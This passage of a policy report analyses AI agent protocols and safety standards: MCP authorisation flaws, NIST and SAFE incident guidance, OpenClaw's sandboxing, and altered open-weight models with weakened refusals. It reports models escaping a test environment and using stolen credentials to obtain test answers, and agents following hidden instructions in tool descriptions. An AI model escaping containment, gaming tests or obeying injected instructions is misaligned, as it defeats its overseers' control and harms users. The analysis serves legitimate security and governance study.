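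MCP's maintainers have changed its security rules quickly. The first version did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. The maintainers added an authorisation framework in March 2025 and tightened it in June and November of that year and again in July 2026. The IETF, by contrast, published TLS 1.3 about four years after agreeing to drop RSA key exchange. But the IETF had a harder task, because it was redesigning the cryptography while MCP's maintainers could borrow existing authorisation rules.

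PyTorch's arrangement also weakens the case for lifetime posts. A small group can act quickly and still face removal if it acts badly.

### Optional locks and a weak way to register

MCP has detailed rules for checking that an application has permission to use a server, but servers don't have to check. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July specification, makes authorisation "OPTIONAL". Servers on the internet that do use it "SHOULD" follow the rules, which in a technical standard means a strong recommendation. Some flexibility makes sense, because a server that gives out public weather forecasts has nothing to protect, but the same flexibility applies to a server that holds customer records.

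*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 working servers on the internet, of which 3,233 (about 41%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. That figure exaggerates the danger, because most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database that someone had left open by mistake, exposing more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. Such mistakes would be harder to make if authorisation were compulsory unless a developer explicitly declared a server public.

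Among servers that do check, Zhou and colleagues concentrated on those that use OAuth, a widely used system that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. An application normally has to register with a service before it can use OAuth, and doing this manually is impractical when thousands of applications may connect to thousands of servers. In March 2025 MCP's maintainers therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which an application registers itself when it first connects. The server then has to handle unknown applications safely, which many MCP server developers lacked the expertise to do.

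The researchers tested 119 servers and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Of these servers, 115 (96.6%) had a flaw involving dynamic client registration. Many of the 325 flaws could leak private data or let an attacker take over an account.

All 119 servers used this registration method, so the 96.6% does not apply to MCP servers in general. Zhou and colleagues started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, of which 1,118 advertised dynamic registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they couldn't test, including 316 behind strict corporate access controls. Those 316 may well be better protected than the ones that remained. Even so, a failure rate this high suggests that the method is too difficult for ordinary developers to use safely.

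In November 2025 the maintainers began to favour a different method, in which an application publishes a description of itself at a web address. The server reads the description there, so it can link the application to whoever controls that address. The July 2026 specification deprecates dynamic registration, so new products should avoid it, but applications may still fall back on it when a server does not support the newer method. The maintainers plan to remove dynamic registration in a future version, and their new policy gives developers at least twelve months to prepare for such removals.

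Keeping the old method spares existing servers a sudden loss of connections, but it also lets careless developers put off the change without penalty, so m in the first section's inequality is close to zero. The makers of the big AI applications could raise m by refusing to connect to servers that offer only the old method, much as Apple rejected long-lived certificates. Doing so would also cut their users off from some tools, which may explain any reluctance.

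Bucknall and colleagues suggest gentler measures, modelled on those that spread HTTPS. Free tools could scan servers for problems, MCP's official toolkits could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and governments or large companies could require verification for critical systems. None of this can work until the specification defines a verified server, and it still doesn't define many important security features.

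### The dispute over launch commands

When an MCP server runs on the user's own computer, the AI application has to start it by passing a command from its settings to the operating system. In April 2026 the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official toolkits did not check this command first, so tampered settings could start harmful software.

Anthropic answered that this was not a vulnerability in MCP. The protocol treats an application's settings as trustworthy, and the application's developer is responsible for protecting them. An update to MCP's security policy later stated this position explicitly.

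One proposed fix would have let applications start only verified servers, each with a published description of how to launch it. No existing local server could have started until its developer published such a description. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers by February 2026, and each new server makes such a change harder.

Anthropic's position is reasonable up to a point, since many programs trust their own settings and an application's developer knows best where those settings come from. But a check in the official toolkits would protect every application built with them, while Anthropic's approach depends on each developer noticing the problem and solving it separately. The specification does ask for one safeguard, according to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), which is that an application should get the user's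 explicit consent before it installs or runs a local server. Consent helps only if the user understands what they are agreeing to.

Anyone could publish a fork of MCP with the stricter launch rule, but hardly any servers would be compatible with it at first. The value of compatibility, k in the inequality, is large here, so network effects keep the existing rule in place whether or not it is the safest one.

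Users also get little help in choosing servers. MCP's official registry, a public catalogue, relies on its community to report bad entries and has put off scanning servers' code. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked normally for 15 versions before an update secretly sent copies of users' emails to an outside address. Nobody yet checks servers for MCP as a whole the way app stores and browser makers check products before admitting them.

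Better rules would not remove all of these risks. Language models sometimes follow harmful instructions in a tool's description or a document, and a protocol transmits those instructions like any others. Bucknall and colleagues point out that developers replace models every few months, so the weaknesses keep changing. New models may also be less likely to follow such instructions.

### What the protocols cannot express

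Even a secure connection says little about who may authorise an action or when a person must step in. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, looked for six features that a group of agents would need to make decisions under human authority. They read the specifications of five protocols and counted a feature only if the text itself provided for it. Their results for the three protocols discussed here were:

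| Feature | What it involves | MCP | A2A | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admitting and removing participants | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Deliberation | Challenging a claim and answering the challenge | Absent | Absent | Partial |
| Voting | Combining the participants' positions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent | Keeping minority views on record | Absent | Absent | Absent |
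| Human escalation | Sending a decision to a person under set conditions | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Audit | A tamper-evident record that others can replay | Partial | Absent | Absent |

The other two protocols, one that routes messages between agents and one that records agents' identity and reputation on a blockchain, did no better. None of the five included voting, dissent or escalation to a human.

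Suppose a bank uses five agents to decide whether a new computer system meets its security rules, and one of them objects that the system doesn't encrypt stored data. The agent can send its objection through A2A as ordinary text, but A2A has no standard way to mark it as an objection, keep it in the final record or pass the decision to a human because of it. The bank has to design those features itself, and another company's agents may not understand them.

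These low scores partly reflect the choice of test. MCP's designers wanted to connect agents to tools, so there is little reason to expect the protocol to include voting. Kang and Diponegoro argue for a separate layer above the existing protocols, which is more convincing than treating every empty cell as a defect in MCP.

The lack of rules on when to escalate to a human matters more for safety. MCP lets a tool ask the user a question, and this has been easier to support since July 2026, but each server's developer decides whether to ask. MCP doesn't require a person's approval for a payment above a certain amount or for the deletion of a database. The client also sends the call again once the user has answered, so a badly written server could make the same payment twice. According to the AI company TinyFish, guidance from the US National Security Agency in May 2026 warned that MCP doesn't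 itself ensure that repeating a request is harmless.

It can also be hard to tell which agent did what. A2A lets agents work together without revealing their plans, prompts or tools. That protects trade secrets, but Xiong and colleagues note that it makes it harder to trace mistakes and assign responsibility. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, introduced signed cards that help confirm an agent's identity. But Smith reports that none of the foundation's ten projects covers attestation (proof that an agent is running the software it should be) or agent identity in general. NIST has begun work on agent identity as part of its own initiative.

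### Safety features outside the shared standard

Companies that want these features can add extensions, which are optional sets of extra rules, to MCP or A2A. If each company wrote its own safety extension, the standard could split in practice while its core stayed the same. There is little sign of this so far. Kang and Diponegoro found four official example extensions for A2A, for purposes such as adding timestamps and tracing messages, and no proposals for extensions that would govern agents' decisions.

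MCP now has an official process for extensions. In notes on a draft of the July release, Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how an experimental extension can become official. One official extension, Enterprise Managed Authorization, lets companies manage their employees' access centrally. Google and PayPal have developed AP2, a separate protocol that works alongside A2A and adds authorisation for payments. Shared extensions reduce the risk of incompatible versions, but support is voluntary, so two products can both comply with MCP and protect their users differently.

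The products built around the protocols already differ more than the protocols themselves. Amazon's service for running agents has its own permission system and activity logs. Microsoft promotes a service that manages governance, identity and monitoring for MCP tools in one place, and smaller companies sell "governance platforms" for MCP. Xiong and colleagues find that permission systems remain inconsistent and that businesses depend heavily on local controls.

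Companies that sell safety controls have a reason to leave them out of the shared standard. In Simcoe and Watson's terms, the private benefit b is small for the tool-call format, which nobody can charge for, and larger for safety controls that customers will pay for. A business that moves its agents to another cloud provider may be able to keep its MCP servers but have to rewrite its rules about what the agents are allowed to do.

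## Rival safety standards for AI agents from governments and industry groups

MCP and A2A connect agents to tools and to each other, but they mostly leave companies to decide what an agent may do and when a person must step in. Governments, standards bodies and industry groups have been writing their own documents on these questions, most of them in 2026. Several are still drafts, and nearly all are voluntary, so a company can pick one or combine the parts it likes.

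### Who is writing what

The US standards agency NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Its work on agents' authority takes place at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds demonstrations with commercial products. The draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlines the project. It consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action. It covers agents that companies run themselves and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

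*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still invited comments and described the project as potential. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, which several NIST documents now use in place of "AI".) The project would produce a voluntary practice guide. Another NIST guide, on monitoring TLS 1.3 traffic, took about eight years.

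Another American text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) from NIST, NSA and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is further along. It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. These organisations should give agents only the access they need, test the controls before relying on them, and be able to block or terminate an agent quickly. After an incident, they should check that containment works before letting agents resume, and notify the government. The text defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's rules or security measures. If an outsider tricks the agent with hidden instructions, the actions count as instructed, so they fall outside the definition.

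Industry has its own proposal for reporting incidents. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Open Secure AI Alliance formed six days later. Within another eight days it had more than 120 members and a draft called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Companies would report incidents and near misses confidentially, and SAFE would analyse the reports, warn anyone affected and recommend better controls. The proposed deadlines include 72 hours for notifying customers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* calls the text a draft meant to start a discussion, so it doesn't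 yet bind anyone.

SAFE could fill a gap. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the security executive Jacob Krell, who says there is often no patch to issue when an agent misbehaves. Krell expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because companies otherwise never publish them.

Several other bodies are at work:

- **IETF.** One working group, Web Bot Auth, is developing a way for automated programs to prove their identity to websites. Work on communication between agents is less advanced. In January, IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) gave one participant's opinion of what to standardise and mentioned a rough charter for a possible group.
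- **W3C.** A community group aims to produce an identity framework for agents, based on open standards, according to W3C. Reports from community groups are not official W3C standards.
- **OWASP.** This non-profit, known for its lists of software security risks, published a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. The list includes misuse of tools and abuse of an agent's identity and privileges. It works as a checklist and has no binding force.
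- **ITU and China.** The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, have started to write standards specifically for agents, Bucknall and colleagues report. ITU standards become compulsory only where a country writes them into its law.

As of mid-2026 no body had ratified a single standard for agent identity, according to Forkast (2026).

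Licences do little to stop people from adapting these texts. American copyright law does not protect works by US government employees, so anyone in the country may copy and change NIST's guidance. OWASP's list has a Creative Commons licence that lets people share changed versions under the same licence. The IETF is stricter about changes to its specifications, but ETSI got round this when it made a variant of TLS by describing the changes in its own document.

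### On whose authority an agent acts

Many people simply give an agent their own password. As NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, explains, the system at the other end may then be unable to tell the agent from its user, and nobody can establish later who did what. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. For an accounts clerk who asks an agent to pay a supplier £400, this could work as follows:

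1. The company gives the agent its own credential and records that the clerk operates it.
2. The agent receives a token, a small signed file that allows it to pay this supplier up to £400 within the next hour.
3. The agent uses a secret key to prove that the token belongs to it, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.
4. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, that agent gets a narrower token, which might only let it read the invoice.
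5. The payment system checks the token and records that the agent paid on the clerk's behalf.

Existing standards such as OAuth already provide most of these pieces, but others, including a way to narrow authority as it passes from agent to agent, are still being developed. Consumer agents are harder to cover because a shop doesn't control the identity of a customer's agent.

NIST's concept paper also attracted more specific answers. The think tank behind Foundation for American Innovation's *Human Anchored Intent Bound Delegation for AI Agents* wants to tie every agent to one real person. SpruceID, a digital identity company, concentrates on permissions that any system can check. This is how the two proposals compare with the official American texts:

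| Text | On whose authority the agent acts | When a person must approve an action |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's August post | The agent has credentials "bound to and by" the identity of the user or system that operates it | No fixed rule, and a warning against asking too often |
| NIST, NSA and CISA's practices | The operator limits access to what the task needs; none of the ten headings covers proof of authority | None of the ten headings covers approval of individual actions |
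| Foundation for American Innovation | One verified human stands behind every agent, without revealing personal details | Authority is temporary and limited to a task |
| SpruceID | Signed policies state what the agent may do | A human "or another authorized agent" approves extra permissions |

All four favour limiting what agents can access, but they disagree about who must be responsible for an agent. Suppose a shop's stock system starts an agent at night to reorder milk, with no employee involved. NIST's wording allows this, because a system may operate an agent. The Foundation for American Innovation would require a verified person. If the agent then needs a bigger budget, SpruceID's approach would let a second agent approve it. The shop could fully follow both NIST and SpruceID without any person knowing about the order.

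South notes in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that some agents act for several users at once. A token can show that each user granted permission, but not whose wishes should prevail when they conflict.

### When a person must approve

None of these texts gives a threshold, such as a sum of money above which a person must approve a payment. Part of the difficulty, according to NIST's post, is that users who get too many requests start to click "allow" without reading them, which NIST calls consent fatigue. Attackers exploit the same habit by sending login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim accepts one. One remedy under development is to have the user approve a plan for the whole task in advance, so that the agent asks less often.

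NIST concedes that "standards may not exist to govern this challenge". Its warning about approval fatigue is sensible, since approvals don't protect anyone if nobody reads the requests. But the warning also gives companies a respectable reason to ask for approval less often, and there is no minimum to stop them from asking too rarely. MCP and A2A don't set one either.

### Why different versions can persist

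In the inequality from the first section, a firm moves to a weaker version when the saving s exceeds the lost compatibility k plus the lost market access m. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every payment above £100, then raises the limit to £10,000. Its employees save time, and every payment still goes through. Nothing changes for suppliers, banks or other companies' agents, so k is zero. If no customer, regulator or insurer asks about the limit, m is also zero, and any saving is enough to justify the change.

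The payment system has to be able to read an agent's token, so a company that invented its own format would find that other systems rejected its agents. This should push companies towards a few common ways of proving authority, even while their rules about what to authorise remain very different. The payment system would accept a token that lets an agent empty the company's account as readily as one limited to £400.

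Competition between standards goes differently when compatibility matters, as the history of the internet shows. In the 1980s the main rival to TCP/IP, the protocols that carry internet traffic, was a set called OSI. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the International Organization for Standardization and the forerunner of the ITU's standards division developed OSI with support from the European Community and large companies such as IBM. But TCP/IP already worked and was spreading quickly. By the early 1990s many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating by email over TCP/IP. OSI died out, except for a few pieces such as the format for web certificates.

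OSI lost to network effects despite official support. Network effects don't influence whether a guideline on human approval is adopted or dropped, so a weak one can stay in use for as long as somebody finds it convenient. This differs from splintering, in which everyone would gain from a common standard, because companies with different approval limits would gain little from agreeing. Most of the benefit of a stricter limit may go to other people.

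### Bodies that work on different layers

There is less rivalry than the number of groups suggests. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found "less direct duplication than you might expect" between the two bodies' work. For instance, one IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their content, but leaves identifying the programs that visit a site to Web Bot Auth. Forkast describes a similar division among three newer IETF proposals, which deal with how agents find each other, how they communicate and how they interact once connected.

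This argument is convincing for technical specifications, where one layer can use another regardless of how it works inside. It also applies to SAFE, which covers what happens after something goes wrong, while NIST's identity project covers permissions beforehand. *AI security has to be built in the open*, from the Open Secure AI Alliance site, divides an agent system into seven layers, including separate layers for approvals, for blocking actions, and for stopping and recovery.

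The idea that the standards divide into layers is less convincing for general security guidance. In April 2026 eight initiatives that write such guidance, including NIST, two OWASP projects and the Cloud Security Alliance, agreed to coordinate under the name MOSAIC. They said that recommendations overlapped and terms were inconsistent. Their admission counts for more than an outsider's complaint because they write the guidance themselves. A division into layers can also leave a question that nobody addresses, as seems to have happened with the threshold for human approval.

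### What a mapping can repair

A mapping is a table or set of references that links each item in one document to the matching items in another. A company that already follows the first document can see how much of the second it has covered. Most items in the practices from NIST, NSA and CISA, for example, carry a code that refers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide that many organisations already use. The item on limiting agents' access refers to the framework's element on permissions, so a company can build on the permission system it has.

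The codes also show the limits of a mapping. Three items share the code for a general element on protecting networks: communication between agents, hidden channels through which an agent might copy a model's weights, and internet access. A company could have good ordinary network security without ever having considered hidden channels. If its auditor ticks off the general element, the mapping makes the company look better prepared than it is. The item that tells operators to give agents clear instructions about the limits of a task has no code, which reveals a gap in the older framework.

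A shared vocabulary helps for the same reason. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on AI systems. It focuses on agents and includes a glossary meant to inform other standards. Comments close on 18 December.

Mappings and glossaries can reduce duplicated work and expose gaps, but they can't make a weak document stricter. If one document requires human approval and another only recommends it, a mapping can show the difference, but a company may still follow the second. MOSAIC can't make its members change a rule or withdraw a text either, because its materials have an open MIT licence and its members remain fully independent.

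### Who leads the groups

The interests of each group's leaders may influence what it recommends. NIST, a US government agency, says its agent initiative is meant to strengthen American dominance in technology as well as trust in agents. That may make its standards harder to accept in China, which is writing its own.

Nvidia started the Open Secure AI Alliance and largely directed it at first (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*). The alliance argues that open models are essential to security. They might be, since defenders can inspect them and run them on their own computers, but Nvidia also sells the chips those models run on. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed, had not joined by early August. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, a different group, Anthropic and IBM each have a co-chair on its technical committee.

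Members have also contributed their own products, including Okta's software for agent identity, which is built on Okta's own protocol, and two security tools from Palo Alto Networks. Shared code can help everyone, including companies that could not afford to write it, but it can also steer a future standard towards designs that the code's contributors already sell. In Simcoe and Watson's game, this advantage is the private benefit b.

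In September, less than two months after its launch, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation (The Linux Foundation, 2026). Vaughan-Nichols writes that companies should now find it easier to contribute without seeming to join an Nvidia project. Nvidia probably made this concession because other companies could stay away. No law required it, and there was no threat of a fork. A neutral host does not guarantee that power will be widely shared, as the Linux Foundation's own Agentic AI Foundation shows, but SAFE's draft principles do say that no single vendor should be able to control its findings.

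### Choosing the lightest text

Whether these documents affect a reluctant company depends on m, and therefore on who asks for them. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that NIST's frameworks are not binding but often influence what regulators expect and buyers require. There is a precedent in cryptography, where US federal agencies must use products validated under FIPS 140-3, so a supplier that wants their business has a definite test to pass. NIST's agent identity project is far from that point because it has not yet produced a rule that products could be tested against.

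Auditors and insurers could also raise m. The NIST, NSA and CISA practices advise developers to work with independent external auditors. The Box Commons' *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), from a little-known group, goes further and proposes requiring agents to have a safety certificate, linked to insurance, before they act in sensitive settings. An insurer that pays for the damage an agent does to others has a reason to charge careless companies more, which would make them bear part of h, the harm they otherwise ignore in their decision. But insurers would first need enough data on agents' failures to set premiums, and the certificate would need a test that predicts how an agent behaves outside the test.

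Until someone imposes such a condition, a company can choose the least demanding text and truthfully claim to follow it. It could give every agent its own credentials, as NIST recommends, advertise that it does so, and never ask a person to approve anything the agents do. In Lerner and Tirole's model of forum shopping, users stop believing a certifier that is too lenient. But here the company assesses itself, and buyers see NIST's name, which they have good reason to trust.

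SAFE has a similar weakness. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), it would require participants to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records. But its backers emphasise learning over blame or enforcement, and companies can decline to take part. Confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, though it also prevents customers from seeing which ones do. The official American practices are more open, since they include notifying the government and sharing information publicly.

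The most promising part of SAFE's draft may be its plan to publish reusable tests and rules that a computer can check. A buyer could run the same test on every supplier's agent and reject those that fail, without waiting for a law. A supplier could still fork the test and remove the hard parts, but the buyer would have no reason to accept that version.

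## Open models and open agent software: copies with stronger and weaker safeguards

A company that dislikes a guideline on human approval can pick a more lenient one. Users of open AI systems can change the safeguards themselves by downloading and altering the software that runs an agent or the model behind it. By 2026 developers had published alternatives to a popular agent, advertising stronger isolation. Thousands of altered models that refuse fewer harmful requests were also circulating.

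### Safeguards that go with the copy

A language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. If a company keeps the weights to itself, users send their requests to its computers, where it can filter the requests, ban an account or withdraw the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer's filters and account bans have no effect. The only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse certain requests, and the user can change that too, because it is stored in the weights.

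Agent software is the ordinary program that turns a model's requests into actions. Its safeguards are code and settings, so anyone who copies open agent software can strengthen or remove them. A permission check decides whether an action may go ahead or needs the user's approval. Isolation, often called a sandbox, confines the agent to a closed-off part of the computer. If an agent misread an instruction and tried to delete a folder of family photos, a permission check would make it ask the user first, and isolation would keep it from reaching the folder.

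### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw is an open source personal agent that runs on the user's computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It came out in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot and spread rapidly from January 2026. By 26 March it had about 336,000 stars on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, according to OSSInsight's *116,000 Stars in 8 Weeks* (2026). Stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest rather than use.

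Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, classified 470 security advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April. They found that each part of the program enforced its own security rules, so repairing one part did not reliably stop attacks that combined several. The framework also never enforced isolation itself, so the strength of any sandbox depended on how the user had configured it.

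The problem is somewhat smaller than the number of reports suggests. By its own count, the OpenClaw project received 1,309 reports between 10 January and 30 April, published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It published 14 of the 109 submitted as critical. OpenClaw's creator complains that many reports merely described things the agent is meant to do, such as running commands. The complaint is fair, but the 535 published reports still average nearly five a day.

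*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a test that found significant vulnerabilities in all six of the OpenClaw-family products it covered. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that companies often base their own closed agents on open projects like OpenClaw or fork those projects directly. A flaw in the original can therefore end up in a product whose buyers have never heard of OpenClaw.

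OpenClaw's security record has improved. The security company Trail of Bits confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in an audit that ended in September 2026. Two were high severity and none was critical, and OpenClaw's developers fixed all those that needed action, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026).

Isolation has remained optional, however, and is off by default, according to OpenClaw's guide *Sandboxing*. Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code, but this was also off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register. Isolation may be off by default because it is inconvenient. For example, the standard sandbox has no internet access, so an agent inside it can't install new software until the user changes the settings.

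### Stricter alternatives and what OpenClaw adopted

Several of OpenClaw's rivals advertise stronger protection. The March figures below come from OSSInsight and the October ones from *Lightweight Variants* (2026), a community guide:

| Project | Safeguards that it advertises | Stars, 26 March | Stars, 18 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoClaw | Each agent runs in its own container, a closed-off environment | 25,489 | 31,000 |
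| ZeroClaw | Limits on folders and commands, and sandboxes provided by the operating system | 28,790 | 33,000 |
| IronClaw | Untrusted tools run in sandboxes and never see the user's passwords | Not listed | 12,700 |

These are not strictly forks, because their developers wrote new code to do the same job. None of the three runs unmodified OpenClaw plugins or skills (sets of instructions that teach the agent a task). That is a loss for users, since OpenClaw had more than 44,000 community skills by June, according to josenobile.pages.dev's *OpenClaw Ecosystem* (2026).

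Safety doesn't seem to be the main attraction of the alternatives. Nanobot, advertised as having a core short enough to read in an afternoon, gained 35% more stars between the two dates, compared with 22% for NanoClaw and 15% for ZeroClaw. A small program isn't automatically safe, either. PicoClaw's developers warn that their program, another popular alternative, may have unresolved security issues and should not yet be used in production.

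Nvidia's NemoClaw wraps OpenClaw in an outer layer of controls. According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices*, NemoClaw by default blocks any access to the network, files, processes and models that its rules don't allow. Users can relax each control. The agent inside is still OpenClaw, so in principle users get stricter rules without giving up its skills.

OpenClaw's developers adopted part of this work. On 18 March 2026, OpenClaw (2026) added instructions for using OpenShell, Nvidia's software for isolating agents, as one of its sandbox options. Nvidia also supplied a scanner that checks skills for hidden instructions. Microsoft built its Autopilot product on OpenClaw and contributes changes back, according to the OpenClaw blog.

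It is much harder to trace any safeguard to the rewrites. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026) already described containers as an option on 12 January, almost three weeks before NanoClaw's code appeared on GitHub, so OpenClaw did not get them from NanoClaw. IronClaw advertises an encrypted store for passwords and other secrets. OpenClaw 2.0 introduced its own store but did not encrypt the secrets on disk. OpenClaw's developers gave security as their reason for moving many functions out of the core program into plugins, though one might expect the same change if small rivals worried them.

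OSSInsight claims that competition was already making OpenClaw better by March. Its evidence is thin, consisting of a discussion about data storage and some security reviews that followed an incident at Nanobot. OpenClaw's creator gives more credit to companies that had started to run the agent in production. The team tightened its rules for those companies, even where this took features away from ordinary users. By August, no rival had pushed OpenClaw to adopt isolation by default, which would help users who never open the settings.

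### How common altered models are

Among copies of open models, researchers have mostly counted those with weaker safeguards. The largest recent survey, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), covers the hosting site Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. Its researchers searched for words used to advertise such models in English, Chinese and Japanese, and looked through the accounts of known producers. A language model then sorted the 17,727 results. It identified 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, and about 338 each month after that.

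Nobody checked the sorting by hand, so the error rate is unknown. The survey also leaves out private copies and other model-sharing sites, and it has no download figures.

An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), identified 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. The altered models averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies roughly 179 million in total.

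That average is a poor guide to a typical altered model. The tenth most popular one had about 2.6 million downloads, so the top ten accounted for at least a seventh of the total. As with MCP's toolkits, automated downloads may also inflate the total. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counts over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026. The two counts cover different periods and lists of models, but altered models seem to account for a small share of all downloads, though still a large number.

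The totals from 10a Labs and from Lin and colleagues can't be combined to measure growth, because Lin and colleagues trained a program to find models similar to a small set of known examples, whereas 10a Labs relied mainly on keywords. Altered models also don't all behave the same way. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so they still refused about a quarter.

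Download counts don't show what people do with a model, so 10a Labs also looked at GitHub, where it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models. It classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers designed them for purposes such as fraud or hacking. The others could be used for harmless or harmful ends. Novelists and security testers, for example, have legitimate reasons to want a model that refuses less. The classification is based on what the applications were built for and doesn't measure how much damage they caused.

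### Why a weaker copy needs no other users

An altered copy of a model works just as well with one user as with many, so network effects don't keep people on the original. The copy can run on the user's own computer without anyone else's cooperation. About 41% of the altered models and copies that 10a Labs found were small enough to run on a good laptop. Programs built for the original usually work with the altered copy too, because both take in and produce text in the same way.

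In the inequality for leaving a strict standard, this makes k, the lost compatibility, practically zero. No gatekeeper has to approve a model that someone runs at home, so m is close to zero as well. The saving s is whatever the user gains from answers that the original model would have refused to give, and even a modest gain is enough to favor leaving.

The pattern is almost the reverse for agent software. A user who wants the stricter NanoClaw gives up OpenClaw's skills, so k works against the safer version. A user who wants weaker protection doesn't need a fork, because OpenClaw's sandbox is already off. Similarly, the banks that could reuse keys under ordinary TLS 1.3 had little need for Enterprise Transport Security.

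The harm also falls on different people. Someone who runs OpenClaw without isolation mostly endangers their own files, passwords and money, and sometimes those of their employer or of people who write to them. They therefore have a reason to choose a stricter version, as Google and OpenBSD did with OpenSSL. Many probably don't because the danger is hard to judge and the sandbox takes work to set up. Someone who chooses an altered model with weaker safeguards may want it because it will help them deceive or attack other people, who have no say in which model is used.

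People who download altered models usually know what they are getting because uploaders advertise the changes, which is how 10a Labs found so many. But customers of an application built on an altered model may not know about it. Buyers of agent software can check whether isolation is on by default but can't easily tell how well it works.

*Beyond the binary*, a report from the European think tank CFG, finds that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to a new task. A company might adapt an open model to answer questions about its products and never learn that the model now refuses fewer requests. Standard tests often miss the change.

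### Hosting sites and licences as floors

Hugging Face could set a minimum standard by refusing to host altered models. It evidently tolerates thousands of them now, even though their names make clear what they are. One large account, with 936 repackaged copies, disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its survey data. 10a Labs does not say whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account. Copies derived from the account's models remained available elsewhere.

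Removing an original therefore does little once other accounts have copied it. Acting against the copying accounts might do more, because three of them produced 52% of the repackaged copies. But 10a Labs counted more than a thousand accounts that redistribute altered models, and some of the others could replace those three. Files also move to other sites and private computers, so a hosting site can make a model with weaker safeguards harder to find without making it unavailable.

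ClawHub, the hosting site for OpenClaw's skills, does more checking. It scans uploads with tools from several companies, including the malware service VirusTotal. In one month in spring 2026, the OpenClaw team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of which were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Users can also avoid the checks by installing skills from their own disks. The checks protect people who rely on the catalogue and want to avoid malicious skills. A warning label on an altered model would only help people find it, because those who look for such models want the weaker safeguards.

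Licences are an even weaker safeguard. OpenClaw's permissive MIT licence lets anyone remove a safeguard. Some model licences forbid harmful uses, and the best known is Meta's licence for its Llama models. Yet Llama accounts for 52% of the altered models and copies of Western origin that 10a Labs could trace to a model family. Llama's popularity explains part of that, so the figure doesn't prove that the licence had no effect, but the licence did not prevent large-scale copying.

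*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives often carry more permissive licences than the models they came from, in many cases against the original's terms. A licence can still influence a company with a legal department and a reputation to protect, but it has little effect on an anonymous uploader.

### Open release or staged release

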